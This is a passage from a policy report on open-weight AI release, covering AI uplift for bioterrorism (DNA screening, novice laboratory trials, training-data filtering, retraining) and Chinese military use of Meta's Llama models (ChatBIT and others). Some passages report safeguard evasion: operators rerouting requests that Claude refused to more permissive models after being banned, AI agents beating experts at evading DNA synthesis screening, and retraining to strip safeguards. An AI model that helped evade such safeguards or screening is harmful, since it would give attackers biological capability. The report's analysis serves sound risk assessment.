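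Advocates can make a good case that screening should replace limits on release. Screening works whether an attacker uses a closed model, a Chinese model, an open model that can no longer be recalled, or a library book. If an effective law stopped 80% (an illustrative figure) of the attacks that an open model would otherwise make possible, an added pandemic risk of 0.1% a year would fall to 0.02%. With a death toll like that of COVID-19, expected deaths would fall from 30,000 a year to 6,000. Much smaller benefits would then be enough to justify publishing the weights.

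Even supporters of screening doubt that it would be enough for more capable models. The 2025 essay behind the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, suggests that much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs make known weapons, but not once models can help with research into new ones. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes a study suggesting that updated screening tools could catch most sequences disguised with current AI, but says it is unclear whether the tools can keep up. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that no single measure is sufficient and recommends both safeguards on models and stronger oversight of DNA synthesis.

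Screening can only supplement other precautions for now, because Congress has not passed the law that would make it a substitute. If Congress does and the law works, the case for withholding models that merely help amateurs will be much weaker, but models that can help design new pathogens will still be a problem.

### Whether open models help defenders more

Even Seger and colleagues granted that openness in software usually helps defenders more than attackers, and Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to the systems they protect. Advocates can extend this argument to biology, where far more people are trying to cure diseases than to spread them. Published weights also offer privacy and the freedom to adapt a model, and they help vaccine researchers whose legitimate questions about viruses might trigger a closed model's filters.

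1a3orn argued that if AI made all laboratory work 40% faster, including terrorists' work, the world would probably be better off. That is plausible if everyone speeds up equally. But the bioterrorism argument is about people who currently can't do the work at all, and a model that enabled them to do it would help them by much more than 40%.

The comparison with software also fails because vaccines take much longer to reach people. Software fixes spread automatically, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested for safety and manufactured, and then health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infections and doubles every week. If nothing slows the spread, the total reaches about 100,000 after 10 weeks and more than 100 million after 20. A vaccine that arrived in five months would be much faster than the COVID-19 vaccines were, but still too late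 to prevent most of these infections. AI can shorten the design stage, but much of the delay comes afterwards.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their analysis of defence to two examples, software flaws and fake sexual images, and judged that defence looked difficult in the second. They did not extend the analysis to biology, so their findings about software don't show that openness would protect people from a pandemic.

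The argument works better for defences that are in place before an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and making society more resilient, and it treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in monitoring. Open models could help health agencies with this work, particularly in countries where American companies offer little support. Developers could also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in DNA screening.

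But most of this doesn't require publishing the weights. Defenders are usually willing to identify themselves, so a company can give them early or less restricted access to a closed model, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity with Claude Mythos Preview. Open weights have the largest advantage for defenders whom companies overlook or can't easily verify, and better access programmes for closed models would reduce that advantage. It is unclear how much biological defence depends on those defenders.

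### If someone else will publish an equal model

A developer may accept that its model would help terrorists and still argue that withholding the weights is pointless, because another company will soon publish an equally good model and a terrorist needs only one capable model, from any developer. The 2025 estimate of 100,000 deaths a year doesn't refute this argument, because it compares open release with a world in which nobody publishes such a model, and one developer usually can't bring about that world by withholding its own weights.

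The developer can delay the first release. If the availability of such a model would cause *D* expected deaths a year, and a rival would publish an equal one after *L* years, holding back saves roughly *D* × *L* lives. With *D* at 30,000 and a delay of four months, it avoids 10,000 expected deaths. Delay helps because better defences arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on the release, so a later release leaves fewer dangerous months before they do.

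The reply therefore succeeds completely when an equally capable model can already be downloaded, because *L* is then zero. Meta was partly in this position with Muse Spark, because an open model had already scored higher on one of Meta's biological tests.

This argument is much weaker for the developer with the strongest model, because nobody can be sure when a rival will match that model or whether the rival will release the weights. If an equally capable open model is as likely to appear in four months as in two years, the average delay is 14 months, and withholding the weights prevents 35,000 expected deaths. A delay of about that length from now would last beyond October 2027, when the American screening policy takes full effect.

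To count as equal, two models also have to be equally useful to an attacker. A model may match another on general tests but be much better at virology, or run on a desktop computer when the other needs a data centre. Releasing it could then add risk despite the matching scores.

The argument also becomes self-fulfilling when several developers rely on it. Each of three leading companies could truthfully say that the other two will publish, and all three would then release models that none would have released alone. A rule binding all of them removes the excuse, but it has to cover every company able to publish an equally capable model, including those in China.

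Some critics want companies to start withholding model weights early, to set a precedent for more dangerous models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is sceptical of this strategy because it would take a hard political fight for an uncertain gain. But it calls publishing a model that might significantly help amateurs make biological weapons "a unilateral and aggressive action". It recommends that companies that publish such a model anyway at least leave virology out of the training data, which might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, and campaign for better DNA screening. A rival could cancel the benefit of filtering by publishing an equal model with the virology left in, but better screening would still help.

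## What experiments show about AI help with biological weapons

Experiments can partly show whether a model gives would-be attackers anything they couldn't get from a search engine. Gopal's exercise could not, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. Several later trials have included one. In those trials, models helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but much less with physical work in a laboratory. The largest trials used models from mid-2025, however, and both closed and open-weight models have improved since.

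### The first trials

Early in 2024 the American research institute RAND published a trial in which 36 people, from novices to experts, wrote plans for a biological attack. Some could use a language model as well as the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports no statistically significant difference in viability between their plans and the others'. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, while an open-weight model without its safeguards would not have refused.

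OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 around the same time. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and used a research version of the model that refused less often. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Advocates of open weights could fairly say in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated uplift. However, the biologists gained more than three times as much as the students. The difference may have been due to chance, but it would also make sense if people need some knowledge to use a model well.

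### High scores on expert tests

Models soon became much better at answering questions about biology. The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025. Its questions describe practical problems with virology experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

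The test's scoring makes the gap look larger than the difference in knowledge. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. On a question with seven statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get everything right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Someone who is right about 91% of statements would score 52%.

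Those two scores match real ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the 107 VCT questions that don't need images. Human experts scored 21.1%, and Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, scored 52%. Of the 12 other open-weight models Reflection tested, GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. A newer test asks about laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Expert biologists typically score below 31% on it, while all 13 open-weight models scored between 48% and 61%.

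Anyone can now download a model that answers questions about laboratory virology better than most virologists do, but that doesn't mean a novice could use the answers. The tests give the model a clear description of the problem in technical language and a list of possible answers. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense.

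### Novices working on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on similar questions. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tests. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet plus several leading closed models of mid-2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

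Access to the models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase by a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The effect is large on either measure and very unlikely to be due to chance.

Novices with models also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

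Models didn't help on one long virology problem, for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with only the internet did slightly better than those with models. A mistake in the instructions makes this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and selecting the right information. An attacker who already had the right paper might therefore gain little from a model.

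The design has other weaknesses. Only the 47 participants who had programming skills and worked on the coding problems were randomly assigned to a group. The other ten answered the short questions, including the VCT, and alternated between working with and without models. The virology comparison therefore rests on ten people. Most of them earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a difficult question when they had no model to ask. A terrorist would presumably try harder, so the internet-only scores may be too low.

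However, the novices did not get the full benefit of the models. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. People who were better at using AI, or more willing to trust it, might have gained more.

Nearly 90% of the participants with access to AI models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. This complicates the case against open weights, because the models were closed. But the participants were answering academic questions, and few of them used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025.

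### Novices in the laboratory

Before 2026, the published evidence on physical laboratory work came from very small trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein fragment. Those with an AI system seemed to do slightly better than those with only the internet, but with so few participants the difference could easily have been chance.

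*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

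The experiment modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

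Only four people with AI models completed all three core tasks, versus five who had just the internet. The table compares these results with those for work on paper.

| Trial | Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
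| Zhang and colleagues | Long virology problem, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The laboratory trial leaves open whether the models made a difference. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the completion rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By conventional standards, reliably detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would take roughly 350 people in each group.

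Less demanding measures suggested some benefit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

When the researchers combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, the upper limit suggests that a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely, at least for untrained people working alone.

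Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits many biologists' view that laboratory skill is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The AI group's opinion of the models fell during the trial, and those who used them most were no better at growing cells.

The trial used models with the companies' safety filters switched off, so its results are a reasonable guide to what novices would get from an open-weight model of similar ability. Given the usual lag behind closed models, open-weight developers had probably matched that ability by the end of 2025.

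### Wrong advice and stronger models

The effect of better models on this result depends on why the novices failed. A more knowledgeable model will help only a little if they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate one could help a lot if the models of 2025 gave them wrong information.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues looked for an explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on DNA assembly. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, the kind of choice a model should be good at.

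According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 of them (21%) assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

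If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have assembled the DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. Even so, the analysis weakens the claim that manual skill was the only serious obstacle.

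Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but it uses tests of models to predict how people will perform, and the 2025 trial showed how unreliable such predictions can be.

Newer models may also take over some of the steps that novices get wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at tests of evading DNA synthesis screening. If agents can do the design work, a novice's poor questions and judgement will matter less, though someone still has to do the laboratory work.

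Some evidence on stronger models comes from written planning exercises. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully workable.

### What forecasters expect

Biologists and skilled forecasters also overestimated the laboratory novices. Before anyone knew the results, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. The smaller increase makes sense because some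 outbreaks would start without AI help, and laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

In an earlier, widely quoted survey that the same institute published in 2025, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the VCT. Most of the experts expected that to take years, but o3 had already done it by the time the survey was published.

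An increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). The total would be much higher if such epidemics typically killed millions. The 2025 essay that estimated 100,000 deaths a year from open release assumed a smaller increase in probability but a death toll at least as high as COVID-19's.

The survey is weak evidence of uplift because its 1.5% estimate depends on a test score, and the experts judged what such a score would mean for real attacks before the laboratory trial showed how little a high-scoring model might help novices.

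The experts surveyed thought the risk would fall to about 0.4% if suppliers had to screen DNA orders and developers kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Critics of open weights can cite this result, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from keeping models closed. Advocates of open weights could argue that most of it comes from screening.

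### Retraining and filtering open-weight models

Trials with a model in its original form may underestimate the danger of publishing its weights, because an attacker can train the model further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous such training could make it by training it on biological tasks relevant to creating a threat and letting it browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much danger.

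This test was stronger than most because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than any terrorist group. The laboratory trial adds some support, since its participants could use o3, among other models, and gained little. But OpenAI measured the retrained model's answers, not how much it helped people. OpenAI's conclusion also applied to one model in 2025 and does not cover the stronger ones that other companies have released since.

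The filtering experiment described earlier suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data could make retraining harder. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which describes the experiment, also reports that filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, so developers seem to have little reason not to try it.

Reflection took a more limited approach with Beam. The company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from the training data, and says it will add filters aimed at individual harms to future models. Beam got the highest score of the 13 open-weight models on the test about human pathogens.

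Filtering may also fail if a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the outputs contain little about biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing distillation of its own models, but the finding is plausible because a model that reasons better can make better use of whatever biology it has learned.

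Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which under its rules means that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Beam scores about twice as high as human experts on two tests of dangerous knowledge, but so do several other models that anyone can download. Because the rating compares Beam with those models, it measures marginal risk more than the total danger they pose.

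### Reports of real misuse

Trials with volunteers can't show whether anyone is trying to use AI for biological attacks. Anthropic has published some of the only evidence from a company's own records, describing five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which users did potentially dangerous biological research with its closed models.

None of the five cases involved a known terrorist. The users were working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They were in countries where the company doesn't offer its service, and they reached the models through resellers or servers in the United States. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

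In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operators of the platform behind them regained access within days. They also changed the platform so that more permissive models would handle requests that Claude would refuse.

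In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. But a stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a full grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the last two cases, the filters interfered little with researchers' work on toxins, because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons.

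These cases support part of the argument for closed models. Filters blocked some requests and pushed one researcher towards less capable models. Anthropic could also investigate the accounts and ban them, which no developer can do to people running downloaded weights. But the chikungunya case shows how easily people can switch to another model, so safeguards on the best closed models achieve less if an unrestricted model is almost as good.

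The absence of terrorists from Anthropic's cases is only weak evidence that none are trying, because the company selected notable cases, did not publish a count of all attempts, and can see only activity on its own service. Anthropic suggests that people who openly state a malicious purpose are usually unsophisticated, while more capable ones disguise their work as ordinary science. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, which illustrates how hard it is to pick out the dangerous projects.

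### What trials can show about a determined group

The laboratory novices had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. They worked alone and could not ask other people for help. A terrorist group might have years, divide the work among its members, and keep going after many failures, and it would need to succeed only once.

Even without AI, a team can be much more likely to succeed than one person. If each person has a 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks, as in the internet group, and ten people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.934¹⁰, or about 50%. Some teams may therefore be able to learn the laboratory techniques without a model. A model would add less to these teams' chances, even though they were already more dangerous.

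But making a weapon requires much more than completing the trial's tasks. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Participants did not have to work in secret, make a dangerous virus in quantity, or release it. A group that can do the laboratory tasks might still fail at any of these, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

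Extra time could make a model either more or less important. People with only the internet may eventually catch up, in which case the model mostly saves time. Or a model may keep a group from giving up by explaining its failures. An eight-week trial can't show which would happen.

Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists. In other trials, biologists gained more from models than students did (OpenAI's early trial) and gained clearly (Anthropic's recent one). A group with one competent biologist who needs help outside their own specialty may be a more realistic threat than a group of novices. The group with a biologist would also start closer to success, so modest help could matter more.

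A trial lasting several months, with small teams that have some laboratory training, would better inform decisions about open weights. One set of teams would use an open-weight model without its safeguards, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third only the internet. None of the trials described here compared the first two, so they don't show how much protection closed models provide against a group trying to get round their safeguards.

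## The argument that China would take American open models

A terrorist needs a model that will answer dangerous questions, but a foreign military can benefit from one that answers ordinary ones, such as what a foreign news report means or how to schedule repairs. The appropriation argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone removing a model's safeguards, and better safeguards would do little to answer it. It runs as follows:

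1. Training a leading model takes money, advanced chips and expertise, and American export controls make the chips hard for China to get.
2. Publishing the weights gives China the finished model without the effort of training it.
3. Licence terms can't stop a foreign military from using it.
4. The model would strengthen China's military, either directly or by helping the Chinese AI industry.
5. Open release therefore undercuts the chip controls, which are meant to slow China's development of such models.

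### The premises

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the same 2024 report on open models, gives the fullest official statement of the argument. In its account, companies in a rival country that start from an American model can learn from its design and spend the money they save on products and marketing. Their government can put its subsidies into other technologies, and military researchers can use the model in private.

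Building on an open model can save a great deal of computing. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model took 135,000 hours of chip time to train. The university researchers behind LMSYS then turned it into a chatbot, Vicuna, by running eight chips for a day. This took 192 hours of chip time, about 1/700 as much.

Licences offer little protection. Llama's terms forbid military uses and espionage, but to enforce them Meta would have to discover that a foreign military was using the model and then find a court with power over that military.

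The claim about chip controls is only partly right. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. Published weights remove the need for chips to train a model, but users still need chips to run it.

How much open weights help China depends on how heavily it uses the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight Llama on a trillion tokens, which took as much computing as running the model on three trillion. A thousand military analysts who each put a million tokens a day through the model would take about eight years to use that many. A hundred million consumers using 10,000 tokens a day each would take three days. Open weights let a military office avoid most of the effect of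 the chip controls, but a company serving the public would still need a great many chips.

NTIA said that the marginal risk from open models to military and intelligence research was unknown. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and pointed out that it could not have done so if those models' weights had been public. But NTIA observed that the hackers had chosen closed models, so adversaries may use them even when open ones are available.

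### ChatBIT

The best-known evidence for the argument appeared on 1 November 2024. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had built a tool called ChatBIT from one of Meta's Llama models. The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published a longer analysis by Cheung, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, which examined ChatBIT and several other Chinese projects. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Reuters relied on Cheung as an outside expert.

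Both drew on a June 2024 paper by Zhang, Li and four colleagues, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. Three of the six worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The six listed only one funder, Beijing's municipal science foundation. "Open-source intelligence" in the title means intelligence from public sources such as news sites and is unrelated to open-source software.

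The researchers complained that existing language models invent facts too often for direct use in military intelligence. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and trained Llama further on them. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that number a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But adapting a finished model normally requires far less data than training one from scratch. Vicuna's developers, for example, had used only 70,000 conversations.

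The team almost certainly used the first-generation Llama 13B, because the researchers' abstract names LLaMA-13B, Meta's spelling for that generation. Other accounts differ. Pomfret and Pang at first wrote that it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Reuters later changed this to "an earlier Llama 13B" in a version of the story carried by Pakistan Today. Cheung also mentions Llama 2, but describes a model trained on a trillion tokens and introduced in early 2023, which fits the first Llama.

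The version of Llama matters because the first version's weights leaked. It is unclear how the ChatBIT team got the weights, but ChatBIT, the standard example of what China can do with a published American model, was probably built on one that Meta had tried to restrict.

The claim that ChatBIT reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance is a misunderstanding. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed other models that were roughly 90% as capable as "ChatGPT-4", and Cheung identifies the model it was compared with as Vicuna. The figure goes back to Vicuna's developers, LMSYS, who had GPT-4 grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna received 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, so the percentage compares Vicuna with ChatGPT rather than with GPT-4. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

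ChatBIT had a modest advantage over Vicuna, scoring 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of another called ROUGE. Both normally run from 0 to 100 and count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer that gave a missile's range as 500 kilometres instead of 50 would lose very few points. A model trained on military dialogues will also tend to use military wording, so it could score higher even if its answers were not much more accurate.

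Cheung describes a more telling example, in which ChatBIT correctly explained the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. Cheung concludes that ChatBIT appears to be a powerful model. That seems too strong for a system that narrowly beat Vicuna, a chatbot more than a year old that cost about $300 to train.

The researchers designed ChatBIT to answer questions and analyse intelligence, and wrote that they would later explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry replied to questions.

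ChatBIT proves that a licence doesn't keep PLA researchers from using a model, but it is much weaker evidence of a military advantage, because a major military could have afforded to build a model like the original Llama itself. The 135,000 hours of chip time that went into Llama would have cost about $270,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Building it also took skilled staff and failed experiments, which a major military could have afforded too.

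### Other Chinese projects that used Llama

Reuters also cited a paper on policing and one from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker with ties to the PLA. Cheung also cited work from an institute under NORINCO, a state-owned arms manufacturer.

| Organisation | Model | Purpose | What the researchers had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy of Military Science and two universities | Llama 13B | Answering military questions from public sources | Slightly higher scores than Vicuna |
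| AVIC | Llama 2 | Jamming enemy radar in air combat | Scores 25–31% higher in a simulation |
| NORINCO institute | Llama 2 70B | Controlling simulated forces in training exercises | An exploratory design |
| Police researchers | Llama | Summarising reports and setting priorities for officers | Studies, including one in the city of Yueqing |

The AVIC project is the closest to a weapon. The researchers used Llama 2 to choose the general settings for disrupting an enemy's radar, and smaller programs to adjust them as the enemy manoeuvred. They measured the improvement with their own scoring system in their own simulation, and a real opponent would behave less predictably. Still, an aircraft maker had found a published American model useful for a purpose its developer had expressly forbidden.

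The policing work shows that critics' worries extend beyond military use. A government can use the same model to sort through social media posts and surveillance transcripts, and Cheung reports that Chinese researchers saw great potential in this.

### Khosla, Andreessen and the Manhattan Project

Months before the ChatBIT report, two American venture capitalists argued publicly about the same danger. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) describes the exchange. Vinod Khosla posted in support of OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing partly for abandoning open release. Marc Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open source. On 2 March 2024, Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Khosla argued that AI was more serious for national security because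 the United States was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win.

Khosla had a financial interest in this, since his firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019. His argument was broader than the one about military use. He thought AI would decide which country prevailed economically and politically, so he saw anything that helped China catch up as a loss.

Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. If AI was like the atomic bomb, he argued, a company such as OpenAI would need strict staff vetting and round-the-clock surveillance and armed guards. He thought its security was so poor that Chinese agents could bribe the cleaners, and he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. He then called the scenario absurd because he saw AI as mathematics, not a weapon, and said that companies of any size should be free to develop it.

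Publishing a closed model gives China nothing new if China can already steal it. But Andreessen offered no evidence that such theft was happening, and labelled it an assumption. Poor security is also a reason to improve it, as Khosla argued. He agreed that the government should provide cyber protection for the most advanced AI and require companies to accept it.

The history of the Manhattan Project supports part of each position. Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb's design despite the guards, which suggests that secrecy eventually fails. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. A critic of open weights can accept that China will eventually obtain or match any American model and still want to delay that.

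The comparison with the bomb is misleading about what a rival would gain. The bomb had one use, and having it changed a country's military position at once. A language model makes no military difference until it becomes part of another system, such as a drone or an intelligence office, which can take years. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained during the exchange that some people who wanted to limit open source invoked military and economic security, while others invoked what he called the fantasy of existential risk.

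### Wynn-Williams's testimony

On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had worked closely with the Chinese government in the hope of doing business in China. Most of the hearing was about censorship and user data, but she also testified that Meta had begun briefing Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, in 2015, and that a "straight line" led from those briefings to China's military use of Llama (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She added that Llama had contributed significantly to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek.

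Meta called her claims false, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reported.

Wynn-Williams was in a position to know about the briefings, and she offered the senators documents about what Meta had promised Chinese officials. But she left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama was released. When Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether Meta was currently giving the Chinese government access to AI technology, she answered that it had been "well reported" that Chinese researchers had used Llama for AI weapons. She was apparently referring to reports about ChatBIT, as Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) pointed out, but ChatBIT is a question-answering system for military use. Her testimony therefore adds no new evidence about Llama.

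There is another reason to doubt that a Facebook briefing in 2015 led to ChatBIT. The ChatBIT team didn't need one to use a model that was circulating freely by 2023. If Meta did help Chinese officials understand AI, that would be serious, but a company with only closed models could have done the same.

Her claim about DeepSeek is partly true. DeepSeek designed and trained its main R1 model itself. In January 2025 it also published several smaller models, which it made by training existing open-weight models on R1's answers. It built two of these smaller models from Llama.

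She also suggested a motive. If a Chinese open model became a serious threat, Meta could present Llama as the American alternative that the country had to support. She presented no evidence that anyone at Meta had planned this.

### Direct military use

Critics of open weights often combine three harms: Chinese forces using an American model directly, the Chinese AI industry advancing faster because of it, and American companies losing business. Each harm requires different evidence, and ChatBIT is relevant only to the first.

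Evidence of direct use goes beyond the papers that Reuters found. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined Chinese patent applications and purchasing records. In October 2024 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied to patent a method of processing satellite imagery that used two small Llama models. That December the institute where Geng works applied to patent a method of turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, with Geng as the first-named inventor. The application mentions Llama and several Chinese models.

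These documents show intentions and designs. Haver expects companies that sell such tools to exaggerate how well they work, and thinks it is unclear how successful the PLA will eventually be with them. Keeping weights private would not have prevented all of this activity. Another PLA institute proposed adapting a model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo service, and OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

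By 2025 the PLA was mostly asking for Chinese models. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry purchasing documents by late May, though some came from the same document. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025), a Reuters story from October, counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) also describes the PLA adopting Chinese systems.

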